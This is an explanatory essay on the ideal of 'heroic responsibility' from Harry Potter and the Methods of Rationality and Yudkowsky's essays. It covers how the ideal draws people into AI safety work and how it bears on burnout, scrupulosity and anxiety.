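# Heroic responsibility in AI safety: how the ideal motivates people and what it costs their wellbeing

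## Where the idea came from and who took it up

Heroic responsibility is the ideal of holding oneself answerable for whether an outcome happens, regardless of one's role, the rules or how hard one tried. Ordinary responsibility ends once a person has done the duties of their role. An engineer who finds a crack in a bridge and reports it to the right office has met her ordinary responsibility. Under heroic responsibility, her job lasts until somebody has closed or repaired the bridge, and if the office loses her report and the bridge collapses, she is still answerable. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named the ideal in a Harry Potter fan fiction, and people trying to prevent a disaster from advanced AI took it up.

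The ideal appeals strongly to someone who believes both that AI could end humanity and that few people are working to prevent it. To such a person, it seems unlikely that somebody else will handle the problem, and having done one's own job properly is no comfort if the outcome is extinction. Yudkowsky holds the first belief about as strongly as anyone does. In *IABIED Book Review*, McAleese (2026) summarizes the thesis of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky's 2025 book with Nate Soares, as the claim that creating superintelligent AI in the near future would almost certainly cause human extinction. Yudkowsky has also been pessimistic about anyone else stepping in. In *AI Visionary Eliezer Yudkowsky on the Singularity, Bayesian Brains and Closet Goblins*, an interview with the science journalist John Horgan, he imagined a Manhattan Project on an island where well-paid researchers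 could work on general AI without their publications bringing the end of the world closer. He said that even there he would face an unknown deadline and would not feel relaxed, and that he saw roughly zero hope of anyone building such a place.

AI alignment is the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers or users intend. AI safety is the wider field that tries to prevent serious harm from AI through research, policy or campaigning. An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of humanity's prospects. An engineered pandemic could be one and, on the view just described, so could superintelligent AI.

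The rationalist community grew up around Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning and around LessWrong, the forum he founded. He also founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Effective altruism (EA) is a movement that tries to find and do what helps others most, and it supplies much of AI safety's staff and funding. The rationalist and EA communities overlap heavily, but many people in AI safety belong to neither and may never have heard the phrase "heroic responsibility".

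### Burnout, scrupulosity and anxiety

Some people who took up the ideal describe exhaustion, guilt or dread, and some of them blame the ideal. But people can feel any of these without holding it. Long hours and insecure funding wear people out in other fields too, and anyone who believes a forecast of extinction has reason to be afraid. Other people hold the ideal without such distress. The words for this distress also have loose and strict senses, which matters when interpreting surveys.

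In everyday speech, "burnout" can mean little more than being sick of one's job. Psychologists who study work use it for exhaustion, detachment and reduced effectiveness caused by chronic work stress. Even in this stricter sense, the World Health Organization classifies burnout as an occupational phenomenon, not a medical condition. Surveys often let respondents decide what the word means, so "I burned out last year" may describe a bad month or a collapse that took a year to recover from.

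Scrupulosity is a persistent, excessive fear of doing wrong or of not doing enough. It is harder to spot because "scrupulous" is ordinarily a compliment. In its clinical form, scrupulosity is a kind of obsessive-compulsive disorder. Intrusive doubts about having sinned or caused harm drive the sufferer to confess, check or ask for reassurance. The relief is brief and the doubt returns, in a cycle that takes up hours or causes enough distress to disrupt ordinary life. Feeling guilty about taking an evening off is not, alone, a diagnosable condition.

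Anxiety, too, is an ordinary and often useful emotion. Clinicians diagnose an anxiety disorder when fear or worry is excessive, persistent, hard to control and disruptive to a person's life. For generalized anxiety disorder, it must last at least six months. "Doom-related anxiety" here means lasting fear or dread tied to the expectation that AI will cause a catastrophe. No diagnostic manual lists it, but a person who has it may also meet the criteria for a disorder.

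### The scene in chapter 75

Yudkowsky published *Harry Potter and the Methods of Rationality* (HPMOR) as an online serial between February 2010 and March 2015. Its 122 chapters run to over 660,000 words and retell the story with a Harry who knows cognitive science and the scientific method. The chapters in the low seventies follow Hermione Granger and several other girls at the school who want to be heroines in their own right. In *Chapter 71* they discuss hunting for bullies to fight. One girl points out that they would lose badly if they found any, and asks whether they couldn't just do the forbidden third-floor corridor, as they are supposed to. Lavender answers that nobody becomes a real heroine just by doing the forbidden things the headmaster tells her not to do. The girls already suspect that a heroine has to go beyond what the adults have arranged for her, and Harry later gives Hermione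 a theory of why.

Chapter 75, online by September 2011, closes that storyline. Hermione says she would have done the responsible thing by telling Professor McGonagall, the deputy headmistress, and letting her take care of it. Harry replies that this is only what someone playing the part of a responsible girl would do. He describes a different kind of responsibility in a passage that LessWrong quotes on its page about the idea: "whatever happens, no matter what, it's always your fault." In his view, telling McGonagall does not pass the responsibility to her. He also rejects the school rules, someone else being in charge, and having tried one's best as excuses. He objects that Hermione talks as if the beating of Hannah, one of the girls, became acceptable once it stopped being Hermione's fault. He thinks a heroine's job is done when the other girls are safe for good.

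Telling McGonagall may well be Hermione's best first move, and she would fail Harry's own standard if she skipped it out of pride. But Harry denies that telling a teacher ends her responsibility. She would still have to watch what McGonagall does, and do something else if it fails.

Harry also uses the word "fault", though he could have made nearly the same point by telling Hermione to keep going until the problem is solved. Readers disagreed early on about how much weight to give this talk of blame. HPMOR Podcast's *(75) Production Notes* (2012) quotes a Reddit user, PlacidPlatypus, for whom it doesn't much matter whose fault a thing is. On that reading, responsibility describes what a person is willing to do about an outcome, not who caused it. This is a gentler doctrine than the one in the passage because it concerns what a person will do next rather than blame for what has already happened.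 The podcast's writer had learned a similar idea from religious parents, and came to doubt their religion partly because the God they believed in plainly did not live by it. He still called the chapter a hard one for him because he was neither a hero nor a god.

The novel contains a warning about the ideal. In HPMOR's *Chapter 91*, after Hermione's death, Severus Snape, the potions master, finds Harry guarding a door. Snape supposes that McGonagall may have sent him as a warning of where Harry will end up if he blames himself for Hermione's death. Harry brushes this off and wants to be left alone. He concedes that Snape was more responsible for the death of Lily Potter, Harry's mother, than Harry was for Hermione's, and that his own guilt cannot compete. Yudkowsky gave the doctrine to a schoolboy and later showed the boy suffering under it, so it would be a mistake to treat Harry's speech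 in chapter 75 as the author's finished advice to his readers. The scene can't show whether readers absorbed the warning along with the ideal.

### The essays of 2008

Much of Harry's speech was in Yudkowsky's essays three years earlier, without the name "heroic responsibility". On 1 October 2008 he attacked the phrase "I'll try" in *Trying to Try* (Yudkowsky, 2008). His example is a person who says she is going to flip a switch. She means that she will make a plan that leads to a flipped switch, and then carry it out. No plan is certain to work, so her sentence already allows for failure. If she says instead that she is going to *try* to flip the switch, and "try" adds any meaning, her goal has changed from flipping the switch to having a plan that might flip it.

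The new target is far easier to meet. Making a million dollars is hard, but someone who only wants to *try* to make a million dollars can spend a spare dollar on a lottery ticket. She has even done her best with the resources available, because she decided which resources counted as available. Yudkowsky thinks that if people set out only to try their hardest, nearly any effort will convince them they have. He makes the same point with a line from the novelist Steven Brust, who contrasts asking what one could do with asking what needs to be done. What needs to be done may cost three times one's life savings. Yudkowsky ends the essay by telling readers that they should win or fail, and that there is no "best."

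This is a claim about human psychology. Yudkowsky allows that for an AI able to rewrite itself, planning to plan well should be the same as planning well. People differ because having a plan satisfies them, and they forget that the plan has to be good.

Some readers disagreed with Yudkowsky's essay in the comments. One, whom another commenter calls Stuart, had tried and failed to become a historian before succeeding as a mathematician, and he thought it would have been dumb to give up sleep and everything else for history. He argued that a half-hearted try is the right amount of effort when a person can reasonably give up or has few resources. This seems correct, but Yudkowsky was writing about people who want a result above all else. Someone who expects AI to kill everyone does not see giving up as reasonable, so Stuart's exception does not help her. Another commenter, writing as an engineer,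 defended trying as a way to gain information. A second rocket may blow up like the first, but this time someone is recording the telemetry. He worried that Yudkowsky, who had said he was not yet ready to write code for a general AI, had found a way to avoid ever failing.

Yudkowsky published *Shut Up and Do the Impossible!* on 8 October, a week after that essay. In it he ranks four levels of effort. The lowest is *tsuyoku naritai*, Japanese for "I want to become stronger", the resolve to do better than one's past failures and not merely confess them. The second is *isshokenmei*, a desperate effort, as if one's own life were at stake. The third is the extraordinary effort, in which a person leaves her training and her comfort zone and accepts the real risk of going outside the system. *[SEQ RERUN] Shut up and do the impossible!*, posted when LessWrong members later republished the essays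 in order, describes the highest level as the point at which you simply shut up and solve the impossible problem.

When Harry tells Hermione that trying her best is no excuse, he is repeating a point from the 2008 essay *Trying to Try*. The person in that essay fools herself about her own effort, and the examples, a switch and a lottery ticket, involve no one else. In chapter 75, Hermione has a competent teacher nearby whose job is to deal with bullies, and Harry says she is just as responsible anyway. This is a much larger claim, and the later arguments about heroic responsibility are mostly about it.

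### The term after 2011

In August 2012 Yudkowsky linked on LessWrong to a Reddit discussion of the chapter, recommending the replies over the original post. LessWrong's wiki also gained an entry on heroic responsibility, which first defined it as the responsibility to get the job done no matter what. According to the page history, editors later added that this includes not shifting any responsibility for finishing the job on to others, and extended the quotation to include Harry's remark that following the rules does not mean you have done your duty. Both changes shifted the entry's emphasis from effort to roles and rules, which the novel had stressed more than the essays.

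The best record of what followed is a list of some forty posts under LessWrong's *Heroic Responsibility* tag, dated from 2008 to April 2026. In January 2014 Soares, later Yudkowsky's co-author, posted "On saving the world". That October Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg posted "A discussion of heroic responsibility", which drew 216 comments, more than any other post on the list. The list also includes open dissent, beginning with Benjamin Ross Hoffman's "Against responsibility" in 2017. The post with the most votes by a wide margin, at 615 points, is "Pain is not the unit of Effort", published in 2020 by a user called alkjash. Readers of these posts evidently welcomed its message that suffering does not measure how hard one is working.

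The list needs careful reading, because four of its essays are older than the term and some of its 2026 entries, such as a post in praise of responding to internet trolls, have negative scores and little visible connection with AI. It shows that people on one forum kept writing about the subject for well over a decade, but not how many people in AI safety hold the ideal or how seriously they take it.

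The idea spread in effective altruism partly under its own name and partly through the older essays. In *How to actually succeed*, posted on the EA Forum, the movement's main discussion site, Arel (2022) based a working method on *Trying to Try*. The reader forms a clear picture of success, tests the assumptions behind it, and finds the single most important next action at each step. Arel also asks readers to be willing to fail and start again, which makes his version much milder than "win, or fail". Other writers on the EA Forum use "heroic responsibility" for the most committed members of the movement, and some say outright that they do not want to encourage it.

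Interest picked up again in late 2025. On 4 November, the alignment researcher John Wentworth published a short LessWrong post called "Heroic Responsibility". Five days later, a user with the pen name Dumbledore's Army answered the usual praise of the ideal in *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* (2025), arguing that a James Bond villain who builds a criminal organisation and a volcano lair takes heroic responsibility as fully as any hero. The villain has also picked an audacious goal, ignored society's disapproval and done whatever it took, and nothing in Harry's speech to Hermione rules him out.

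## What the ideal demands and how far it reaches

In his speech to Hermione, Harry makes four claims without separating them: that the outcome is what counts; that handing the problem to someone else does not end one's duty; that rules, rank and having tried are no excuse; and that the duty lasts until the problem is gone for good. Some are much more reasonable than others, and a person can hold one without the rest.

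### The four parts of the rule

Ordinary responsibility is mostly about conduct. A lifeguard who watches her stretch of beach and swims out the moment she sees someone in trouble has done her duty, even if the swimmer drowns. By Harry's standard she has failed, because the swimmer is dead. This standard differs from plain consequentialism, the view that results make an act right or wrong, though some readers equate the two. A consequentialist can still say that the lifeguard made the best choice open to her and did nothing wrong, but Harry doesn't accept having tried one's best as an excuse.

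His point about delegation is easier to defend, and John Wentworth explains it well in his November 2025 post "Heroic Responsibility". Wentworth imagines owning a car dealership that has sold a car with a faulty part. Sales passes the complaint to legal, legal passes it to the garage, and so on. No department treats the problem as its job, so it falls to him as the owner. Next he hires Bob to run the advertising, but on some days Bob sends out no ads. The ads are Bob's job, but Bob isn't going to solve the problem, so he has to get Bob working or find somebody else. Finally he hires an outside agency, and its departments pass his complaint around just as his own did. To get the ads out, he has to chase the problem through a bureaucracy he doesn't control.

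The owner can delegate the work at every stage, but he remains responsible for whether it gets done, just as Hermione would still have to check on McGonagall. He needn't check everything, though. In the comments on Miranda Dixon-Luinenburg's 2014 post, "A discussion of heroic responsibility", one reader pointed out that a nurse who is responsible for her patients shouldn't grow her own wheat for fear that the food supply will fail, because that would take time away from their care. On this reader's account, when somebody lets her down, she can say only that she trusted them too much, not that they should have got it right.

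Several people rightly told Wentworth that a business owner was a poor example, because everyone already expects an owner to look after the business. A better example is a junior employee in the legal department who sees the complaint going round and visits each department head until one of them takes it. Nobody would have blamed her for getting on with her own work. Another commenter gave the example of E. D. Morel, who worked for a British shipping company in the 1890s. Morel noticed that its ships carried guns and manacles to the Congo and came back with rubber. He worked out that armed men were taking the rubber by force and made it his mission to stop them, though none of this was part of his job.

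People ordinarily accept rules, rank and effort as excuses, within limits. A junior accountant who follows procedure and reports a problem to her boss has usually done enough, though people would think less of her if she knew the boss was the thief. Rules and rank are easier to give up as excuses than effort, because a person can break a rule or go over someone's head but can't do better than her best. Taken literally, Harry blames people for failing at things they could not have done. Yudkowsky's essay on trying offers a kinder reading, which is that people are bad at judging what their best is, so they shouldn't take comfort in it while there is still time to act. That is good advice before the event but a bad way to judge oneself afterwards, because it may really have been one's best.

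Ordinary duties also tend to end, as when a shift finishes or a contract runs out. Hermione's duty lasts until she has done, in the words LessWrong quotes, "whatever it takes to protect the other girls, permanently." This burden is heavier when the problem has no end. Someone can finish inventing a vaccine, but the work of keeping a school free of bullies never ends, because new pupils arrive every September.

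### The nurse and her patient

Dixon-Luinenburg was a new nurse in Canada when she asked how Harry's rule could apply in a hospital. She quoted a medical intern's account of how a patient gets better. The intern sees an odd test result and asks a specialist, who knows nothing else about the patient and recommends a scan he couldn't perform himself. A technician does the scan with only a vague idea why. A second specialist chooses the drug, a pharmacist works out the dose and a nurse gives it. Nobody in the chain understands the whole case, but the patient still improves. The intern concluded that he had to lose some of his delusions of heroism and become a well-functioning gear.

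In the comments she described a patient who weighed 600 pounds and was in heart failure, with fluid backing up into his lungs. Diuretics, drugs that make the body shed fluid, had no effect at safe doses, and higher doses could have destroyed his kidneys and his hearing. Normally he would have gone on a ventilator around the third day. At his weight and with his medical history, that meant about six months in hospital with a tube in his windpipe, so the doctor wanted to delay it as long as possible. Dixon-Luinenburg thought this was a good reason to wait.

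Suppose a patient's breathing gets worse one night. Ordinary responsibility requires his nurse to notice, write it down, tell the doctor, follow the doctor's orders and brief the nurse on the next shift. If the patient dies the next day, she may grieve, but by that standard she did her job.

Under Harry's rule, she has to ask whether the patient is going to live, and the answer depends on the doctor's plan as well as on her own work. After telling the doctor, she has to check whether the doctor acts, ask what signs would show that waiting has become a mistake, and go to someone senior if those signs appear and nothing happens. One commenter drew up a similar plan for Harry: inform McGonagall, monitor the situation, and escalate if it doesn't improve. The commenter meant this as an alternative to heroic responsibility, but another replied that it was an excellent example of it.

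The nurse can't use the doctor's rank as an excuse, but that rank is some evidence that the doctor is right, because the doctor has more training and has probably thought harder about the ventilator. A nurse who mistakes being responsible for the outcome for being right about the treatment will harm people. Dixon-Luinenburg wasn't sure that she and the doctor had disagreed about much. On most nights, then, a sensible nurse who follows Harry's first three claims will do the ordinary job with some extra persistence.

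The difficulty starts with the claim that the duty lasts until the problem is gone. One commenter thought heroic responsibility was incompatible with weighing the sacrifices involved, so a nurse would have to work 24-hour shifts if a patient's recovery required them. One answer is that exhausted nurses make mistakes, so a nurse who cares about outcomes should go home. But the same commenter also observed that a technology only has to be invented once, while sick patients keep coming, and doubted that anyone could take heroic responsibility for patients without giving up nursing to work on the root causes.

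Dixon-Luinenburg followed this chain upwards. If the hospital keeps failing patients, the heroic job is to fix the hospital, and above that the health system. She thought that Canada's Minister of Health could do good by taking heroic responsibility for that system, but that a nurse couldn't fix it from her position in it. She wrote that the idea had become part of her values and that she would probably leave nursing. She also decided not to teach it to her colleagues, because she expected them to feel that she looked down on them or, if they accepted it, to burn out. She predicted that if average people in average conditions took up the ideal, they would all get in each other's way and 99% of them would quit a year later. That figure is a guess by someone who held the ideal and had watched her colleagues at work.

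Another commenter objected that if everybody in a hospital is responsible for everything, the hospital can't hold anyone in particular to account. If Alice makes a mistake, Bob, Carol and Dan are also at fault for not stopping her. This is a strong objection to a hospital adopting the ideal as policy, but a weak one to a single nurse holding herself to it, because the hospital can still use its ordinary rules about who is responsible for what.

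### AI risk in the patient's place

Much of this depends on whether the nurse trusts the hospital. A commenter on Dixon-Luinenburg's post argued that anyone who trusts the system as a whole has to avoid disrupting it, while anyone who doesn't can more or less ignore it and do good alone. Someone with Yudkowsky's view of AI doesn't trust the system.

An alignment researcher might find that a safety test used by AI companies misses a dangerous kind of behaviour. She tells the companies, and when nothing changes, she publishes the result and writes to officials. So far she is doing what the nurse did. But the nurse can escalate to people who know how to treat heart failure and have the authority to do it. If the researcher believes that nobody knows how to align a superintelligent AI, and that no government will stop companies from building one, she runs out of people to escalate to and the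 problem remains hers.

She also lacks some things that made the nurse's duty bearable. Nobody takes over from her at the end of a shift. The nurse may learn within hours whether she was right to worry, while the researcher may work for years without finding out whether she has lowered the risk at all. The intern could take comfort in being a gear in a working machine, but the researcher has no such machine around her. One advantage she has is that her duty could end in a way that a nurse's can't, because people might in principle solve alignment for good.

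All of this assumes that she is right about the institutions. One of Dixon-Luinenburg's commenters argued that people who fail to act in a crisis usually have a sense of responsibility but don't know when the system may fail or what to do if it does. The commenter thought that people do better to trust the system most of the time, because it has more information, training and resources than they have. Another commenter disagreed about why people fail to act. Still, the first commenter's argument points to a gap in the ideal. A researcher who holds herself answerable for the outcome has a strong motive to find out whether anyone else is handling it, but that doesn't make her good at finding out. If she wrongly concludes that nobody is, she takes on the burden of a problem that other people are already dealing with.

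### Whether the duty is chosen

Wentworth defined heroic responsibility as making it his job to ensure a problem gets solved if nobody else will solve it. A commenter objected that nobody is going to solve countless problems, so the definition seems to make all of them his job, which is absurd. The commenter wondered whether the ideal really meant picking the problem where an hour of one's time does the most good, or the one where one has the biggest advantage over other people. But effective altruists already give that advice, and it is hard to see what is heroic about it. A reader of the 2014 post had pointed out that anyone who accepts the literal version lets someone die about 1.8 times per second.

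Wentworth's defenders gave two replies. The first was that heroic responsibility covers every part of a problem, but only for the problems a person has chosen. The car dealer has to chase the ad agency's IT department, but doesn't have to fix the advertising of the restaurant next door. The second was that people choose heroic responsibility for themselves rather than having it assigned to them. If someone decides against it, the problem may stay unsolved, but she hasn't failed in a responsibility.

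These replies repair Wentworth's definition and fit how Yudkowsky has used the idea. In a comment on Dixon-Luinenburg's post, he said his partner was spending the winter in Chile to escape her seasonal depression, and he was wiring up 25 LED spotlights as an artificial sky for her return. He doubted he would have done either without his strange concept of responsibility. But he added that nobody can make a heroic effort to save everyone, and quoted his own version of Dumbledore, who tells Harry that a chessboard has only one king, the one piece a player will sacrifice any other to save.

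The replies fit Harry's speech less well, because he tells Hermione that whatever happens is her fault, without limiting this to problems she has picked. In their favour, Hermione already accepts that she should protect the victims, and she and Harry are arguing only about what this requires. One reader of Wentworth's post had found the ideal immensely toxic in a friendship with a woman who threatened suicide and told him it would be his fault if her life came to ruin. He got out by deciding that he was not ultimately responsible. Another commenter asked whether it was still heroic responsibility if someone else pushed it onto him. A third noted that, by the logic of Harry's speech, her pushing it onto him would be no excuse either. The freedom to choose one's problems protects people who feel able to refuse them, and he evidently hadn't felt able to.

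Someone who thinks that AI will probably kill everyone is in a similar bind, even if nobody is pressing her. In theory she could become a nurse instead, but she would expect AI to kill her patients, along with anyone she might have helped through another cause. If she ranks problems by importance, AI comes first. Limiting her responsibility to problems she has chosen doesn't help much either, because this one includes technical research, the conduct of companies, the law, diplomacy and public opinion, and she has agreed to answer for all of them.

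Even after these replies, she can believe both that extinction would be the worst thing that ever happened and that she would do no wrong by spending her life on something else. How bad an outcome is and whether she had a duty to prevent it are different questions, whatever the stakes. If she can't accept this, it is probably because she already believes she must do as much good as she can. That belief already makes her responsible for the problem, and heroic responsibility then removes her excuses.

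She can also separate how she acts from what she believes about blame. A commenter on Wentworth's post brought in the Shapley value, a way of dividing credit for a joint result. Each person's share is the amount they add when they join the effort, averaged over every possible order of joining. If saving a patient requires both the nurse and the doctor to act, whoever joins first adds nothing and whoever joins second adds everything, so each gets half the credit. If a thousand people are all necessary, each gets a thousandth. Under Harry's rule, each of the thousand takes all the blame for a failure, which can't be an accurate account of who caused what. The commenter thought that believing it is a kind of self-deception, but that acting as though the whole job were one's own can still help, because it stops problems from being neglected when everyone assumes someone else will handle them.

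This is a good distinction, and it gives a researcher a reason not to think she would be entirely responsible for everyone's death. It may not relieve her much, since a thousandth of eight billion deaths is still eight million.

Asking what needs doing may help her more. In Secular Solstice's *Does Somebody Have To*, a speech for the rationalist community's winter gathering, the speaker describes heroic responsibility as taking failure on one's own shoulders. The speaker admires the trait but also questions it, asking first whether somebody does have to. Our researcher will say that somebody has to prevent extinction. But she could say no to the fourth meeting of the week, or to answering every bad argument about AI on the internet, and she might find that she has less to do than she thought.

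### Moral limits and giving up

People also worry that a duty to succeed "no matter what" permits anything. One commenter under Wentworth's post thought this was almost backwards, because a person who takes heroic responsibility has to keep at the job until it is really done and also stay within the bounds of deontology, meaning moral rules that forbid certain acts even when breaking them would bring better results. The commenter added that she mustn't talk herself into convenient conclusions and has to recognise when to give up. If the dealership is heading for bankruptcy whatever happens with the ads, the owner should notice this and decide to give up.

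Little of this is in Harry's speech. The rules he dismisses are school rules, so his words are compatible with moral limits, but he doesn't mention any, and "whatever it takes" suggests there are none. People who use the term also disagree about whether it includes moral limits. The post *Heroic responsibility is morally neutral* counts Osama bin Laden among those who took heroic responsibility, alongside Martin Luther King, because each man decided that leading a movement was his job. Bin Laden wouldn't qualify if moral limits were part of the ideal. The post also counts the founders of a movement to bring down house prices and the neighbours who will do anything to block a new building. The ideal that Wentworth's commenter seems to be proposing is better, but readers who have only Harry's speech would have to supply the limits themselves.

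A commenter defending the ideal under the 2014 post proposed a different limit. The commenter defined heroic responsibility as using whatever resources will bring about the result, unless that means sacrificing too much relative to the benefit. This limit is sensible for advertising and for the nurse, who shouldn't wreck the ward to save one patient. But it barely restrains someone who expects extinction, because almost no sacrifice is too great by comparison. Only absolute prohibitions would restrain that person, and those would have to come from outside this definition.

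Giving up is also harder for her than for the car dealer, who can close the business and do something else. She can drop a research project that is going nowhere, and by her own standard she should, since the outcome is what counts. But she can't drop the aim without, as she sees it, accepting that everyone will die, so when one project fails, she has to start another.

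## How the ideal draws people into alignment work

People who can't give up the aim of preventing extinction were often students with other plans when they took it up. Most of the reasoning that persuaded them consists of factual claims. Heroic responsibility comes in only at the end, but it changes what they think they have agreed to.

### The recruitment argument

Suppose a mathematics student reads that advanced AI could cause human extinction, that few people work on preventing this, and that no company, university or government is on course to solve the problem. If so few people are working on it, one more could make a real difference. The work needs people who are good at mathematics, so she could be that person.

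Any of these empirical claims could be false. The first is a forecast that experts dispute. The claim that few people work on the problem can go out of date. Oliver Habryka, a manager of the Long-Term Future Fund, an EA fund, wrote in its grant report *April 2019* (2019) that only in recent years had people been able to work on alignment and also have funding, status and a stable social life. An extra person doesn't necessarily help a small field, since it may be small because nobody knows how to make progress in it. Whether this student would be useful depends on abilities she probably can't judge well at nineteen.

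Even if all the claims are true, they show only that she could do a great deal of good by working on AI. To conclude that she has to, she also needs a moral premise, and heroic responsibility supplies one. If no institution is handling the problem, she takes that as the reason it is her responsibility, though an ordinary person might see it as a good reason to stay away.

Nate Soares gave the case for joining a memorable form in January 2014. Writing under his LessWrong username, So8res (2014), in *On saving the world*, argued that if a single person has a one-in-a-million chance of saving the world, "there had better be a million people trying." He didn't mean the numbers literally, but they work out quite well for him. If a million people try, and each has an independent one-in-a-million chance, the probability that at least one of them succeeds is

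$$1-\left(1-\frac{1}{1{,}000{,}000}\right)^{1{,}000{,}000}\approx 0.63$$

A million people have good reason to try, though each of them should expect to fail. But a student who joins because a small chance is worth taking and also accepts Harry's rule would have to blame herself in the 37% of cases where nobody succeeds.

Soares's line can also lighten the burden. One commenter under his essay had always thought saving the world was impossible and hardly even a coherent goal, but found it much less scary to think of being one of a million people working on it.

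### Soares's own path

Soares begins his account of how he came to work on AI long before he had heard of the problem. He grew up Catholic in a village of about 1,200 people. On his eighth birthday he asked his priest how he could do something for the Lord, and the adults made such a fuss that he realised the question was rare. He couldn't understand why people who thought they had God's instructions did so little for the sick and the dying.

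At fourteen he learned how the US government works. He had assumed that very clever people had designed it with great care, but he found a clunky mess full of loopholes. The adults he talked to praised his critical thinking and went back to what they were doing. So he decided to save the world. He didn't expect to manage it, but he thought that if everyone gave up because success was so unlikely, the rare person who could succeed would never try.

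For about the next nine years he tried to design a better social system and find a way to get people to adopt it. He went to college in Washington, D.C., to study political science, switched to economics, attempted three startups and became a software engineer at Google. After work he wrote a book about reforming government and built a website to teach people to think more clearly. While researching the website he kept coming across Yudkowsky's essays, which made the same points better. It took him a while to notice that Yudkowsky was also leading readers towards a large problem, and that it was more urgent than his own. He compares the realization to having ten years' worth of wind knocked out of him.

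Soares knew he had learned about AI risk from one persuasive writer and might be biased towards that writer's view, so he spent many months working through the question from the beginning. He watched for traps such as Pascal's mugging, an argument in which the stakes are so enormous that even a tiny probability seems to force a person to agree. By July 2013 he had accepted MIRI's conclusions. When people asked where his passion came from, he answered that it "was not recently kindled, it was merely redirected."

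He had therefore reached the moral conclusion of the recruitment argument about a decade before he accepted its facts. He already believed that institutions fail and that he had better do something about it himself. Combined with a different set of facts, that belief led him into government reform. By 2005 he had already promised to save the world, about three years before *Trying to Try* and five before the first chapters of HPMOR, so neither can have given him the motive.

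His word "merely" probably understates what changed in 2013, though. Soares describes a burst of productivity after he refocused on AI. He attributes this partly to the new task being easier, because reading mathematics textbooks is a joy compared with trying to convince the whole world of strange ideas. Part of it also came from his terror that he had arrived too late to do more than earn money and give it away.

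He also told this story after he had changed course, in answer to people who wanted to know where his passion came from. He warns that it makes him sound far more intense than he was. He says that saving the world often felt like an unusual hobby alongside a normal life, and that most of his friends would be surprised to read the account. He also admits to leaving out cycles of guilt and a year of burnout, which makes the essay misleadingly clean as a model of how to become an alignment researcher.

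### The early high

Excitement, as well as duty, draws people in. Luisa Rodriguez is a podcast host at 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that encourages people to spend their careers on the world's most pressing problems. In June 2026 she told Spencer Greenberg, the founder of the self-improvement site ClearerThinking.org, that she had felt a high when she first became convinced that risks to humanity's survival were real. She had learned something important and true that few people were taking seriously, and she had a chance to work on it. She also found the ideas interesting, almost like a good science-fiction novel. She felt awkward about having enjoyed it, but therapists who treat people working on these risks had told her that the experience is fairly common.

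Greenberg wasn't surprised. He thinks people find it incredibly attractive to have special knowledge that matters to the fate of the world. They also get meaningful work and a community that shares their ideas. Two commenters under Soares's essay had described the appeal of such a community twelve years earlier. One thought LessWrong's members shared an inability or unwillingness to keep important beliefs separate from the rest of their lives. The other replied that this was one of the things that made LessWrong feel like home.

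Greenberg added that special knowledge attracts people in many other domains too. This should worry a new recruit more than it seems to have worried either of them, because the high would feel the same if the claims about AI were false. A student who enjoys being one of the few who can see the truth has a reason not to look very hard for objections, and she may mistake her excitement for a sign that the argument is strong. Soares's months of checking were a good response, but not everyone has the patience for that at twenty.

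Greenberg also brought up status, saying that people in a community that values hard work can come to feel that others will admire them more the harder they push themselves. Rodriguez recognised this in herself. She had been telling herself that she wanted to work harder purely for impact, but on reflection, part of her wanted other people to admire her for working hard, and part of her wanted her manager to think she was a good student. Heroic responsibility probably makes this reward larger, since a community that admires the ideal will admire whoever seems to live up to it most fully. The ideal also flatters readers who take on the whole problem, because they can see themselves as heroes, as Hermione and her friends already wanted to be, and not just as people who have learned an alarming fact.

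Some recruits may need little sense of duty because the work excites them. In excerpts she posted on the EA Forum, Rodriguez (2026) asked Greenberg whether motivation comes from guilt and shame or from excitement about helping to shape the world. Two people could do the same job for these different reasons. But Rodriguez doesn't find it easy to choose excitement over guilt. She said that in her own world it is simply true that people who aren't doing more should feel guilty. Excitement doesn't protect people from problems that may come later either, and 45% of respondents to a small survey by Greenberg's team had at least considered cutting back or leaving.

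### The novel as a recruiting tool

In late 2020, Open Philanthropy, a large funder of EA and AI safety work, invited people whose careers it thought especially promising to say what had brought them into the field. Most were doing or considering "longtermist" work, which aims to improve the long-term future and includes AI safety. Rose's *Introduction & Takeaways* lists Yudkowsky's works among the influences that did best on several measures, alongside organisations such as 80,000 Hours and the works of the philosophers Nick Bostrom and Peter Singer.

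Rose also read the life stories of the 217 respondents and tagged how each first encountered effective altruism or related ideas. Personal contact was the most common route, but HPMOR was common enough to get its own tag. If a friend mentioned the novel in passing and the respondent loved it and ended up spending a lot of time on LessWrong, Rose credited the novel, not the friend. A somewhat larger share of these respondents came in through HPMOR than in the 2020 EA Survey, which was open to anyone and had about ten times as many respondents. The median respondent first encountered the ideas at 20, in about 2015, so these figures describe how people found the field a decade or more ago, and students today may find it quite differently.

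Funders had already acted on the belief that the novel recruits people. In the Long-Term Future Fund's 2019 report, Habryka wrote that a substantial number of the community's top people had entered it after reading HPMOR and feeling a deep connection to it, including some of that round's grant recipients and some of the people awarding the grants. He recommended giving Mikhail Yagudin $28,000 to distribute copies to about 650 contestants at two mathematics olympiads, or roughly $43 per contestant. The fund didn't end up paying, because a private donor funded the project before the charity that had to approve the fund's grants had decided.

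Habryka wanted to reach olympiad contestants because they are very able and haven't yet made many of the big decisions in their lives. He recommended the novel mainly because it teaches people to think scientifically, and mentioned only briefly that some of its characters care about humanity and take significant actions to make the future go well. Even if everyone he had in mind did join because of HPMOR, this doesn't show how much heroic responsibility influenced them. Chapter 75, which explains the idea, is one of 122 chapters, and the novel's jokes, magic and mystery may also have attracted readers.

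Samin (2025), in *No one has the ball on 1500 Russian olympiad winners*, described a separate and much larger giveaway in Russia, for which he had crowdfunded a printing of 21,000 copies of HPMOR. From December 2022, his group sent copies to students who had won olympiads in mathematics and the sciences. By January 2025 he had contact details for 1,500 of these winners and was looking for someone to talk to the most promising ones about AI risk. He claimed that almost everyone of Russian origin who works on AI safety got into it because of HPMOR, and he thought the novel makes people with that background do more to try to save the world.

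Two medallists from the International Mathematical Olympiad replied to him. One had got into AI safety partly through reading HPMOR ten years earlier and thought the plan extremely reasonable. The other saw no value in giving the novel to potential alignment researchers. A commenter on LessWrong said the plan screamed "cult tactic". Samin answered that he wanted capable people to learn about what is probably humanity's most important problem and decide for themselves whether to work on it. That answer is fair for the phone calls but fits the novel less well, because Samin agreed with another commenter that the book works mostly by making the surrounding ideas attractive and fun, not through what readers learn from it. A reader who loves the book may be less ready to judge the argument for herself, though every student who received a copy had asked for one.

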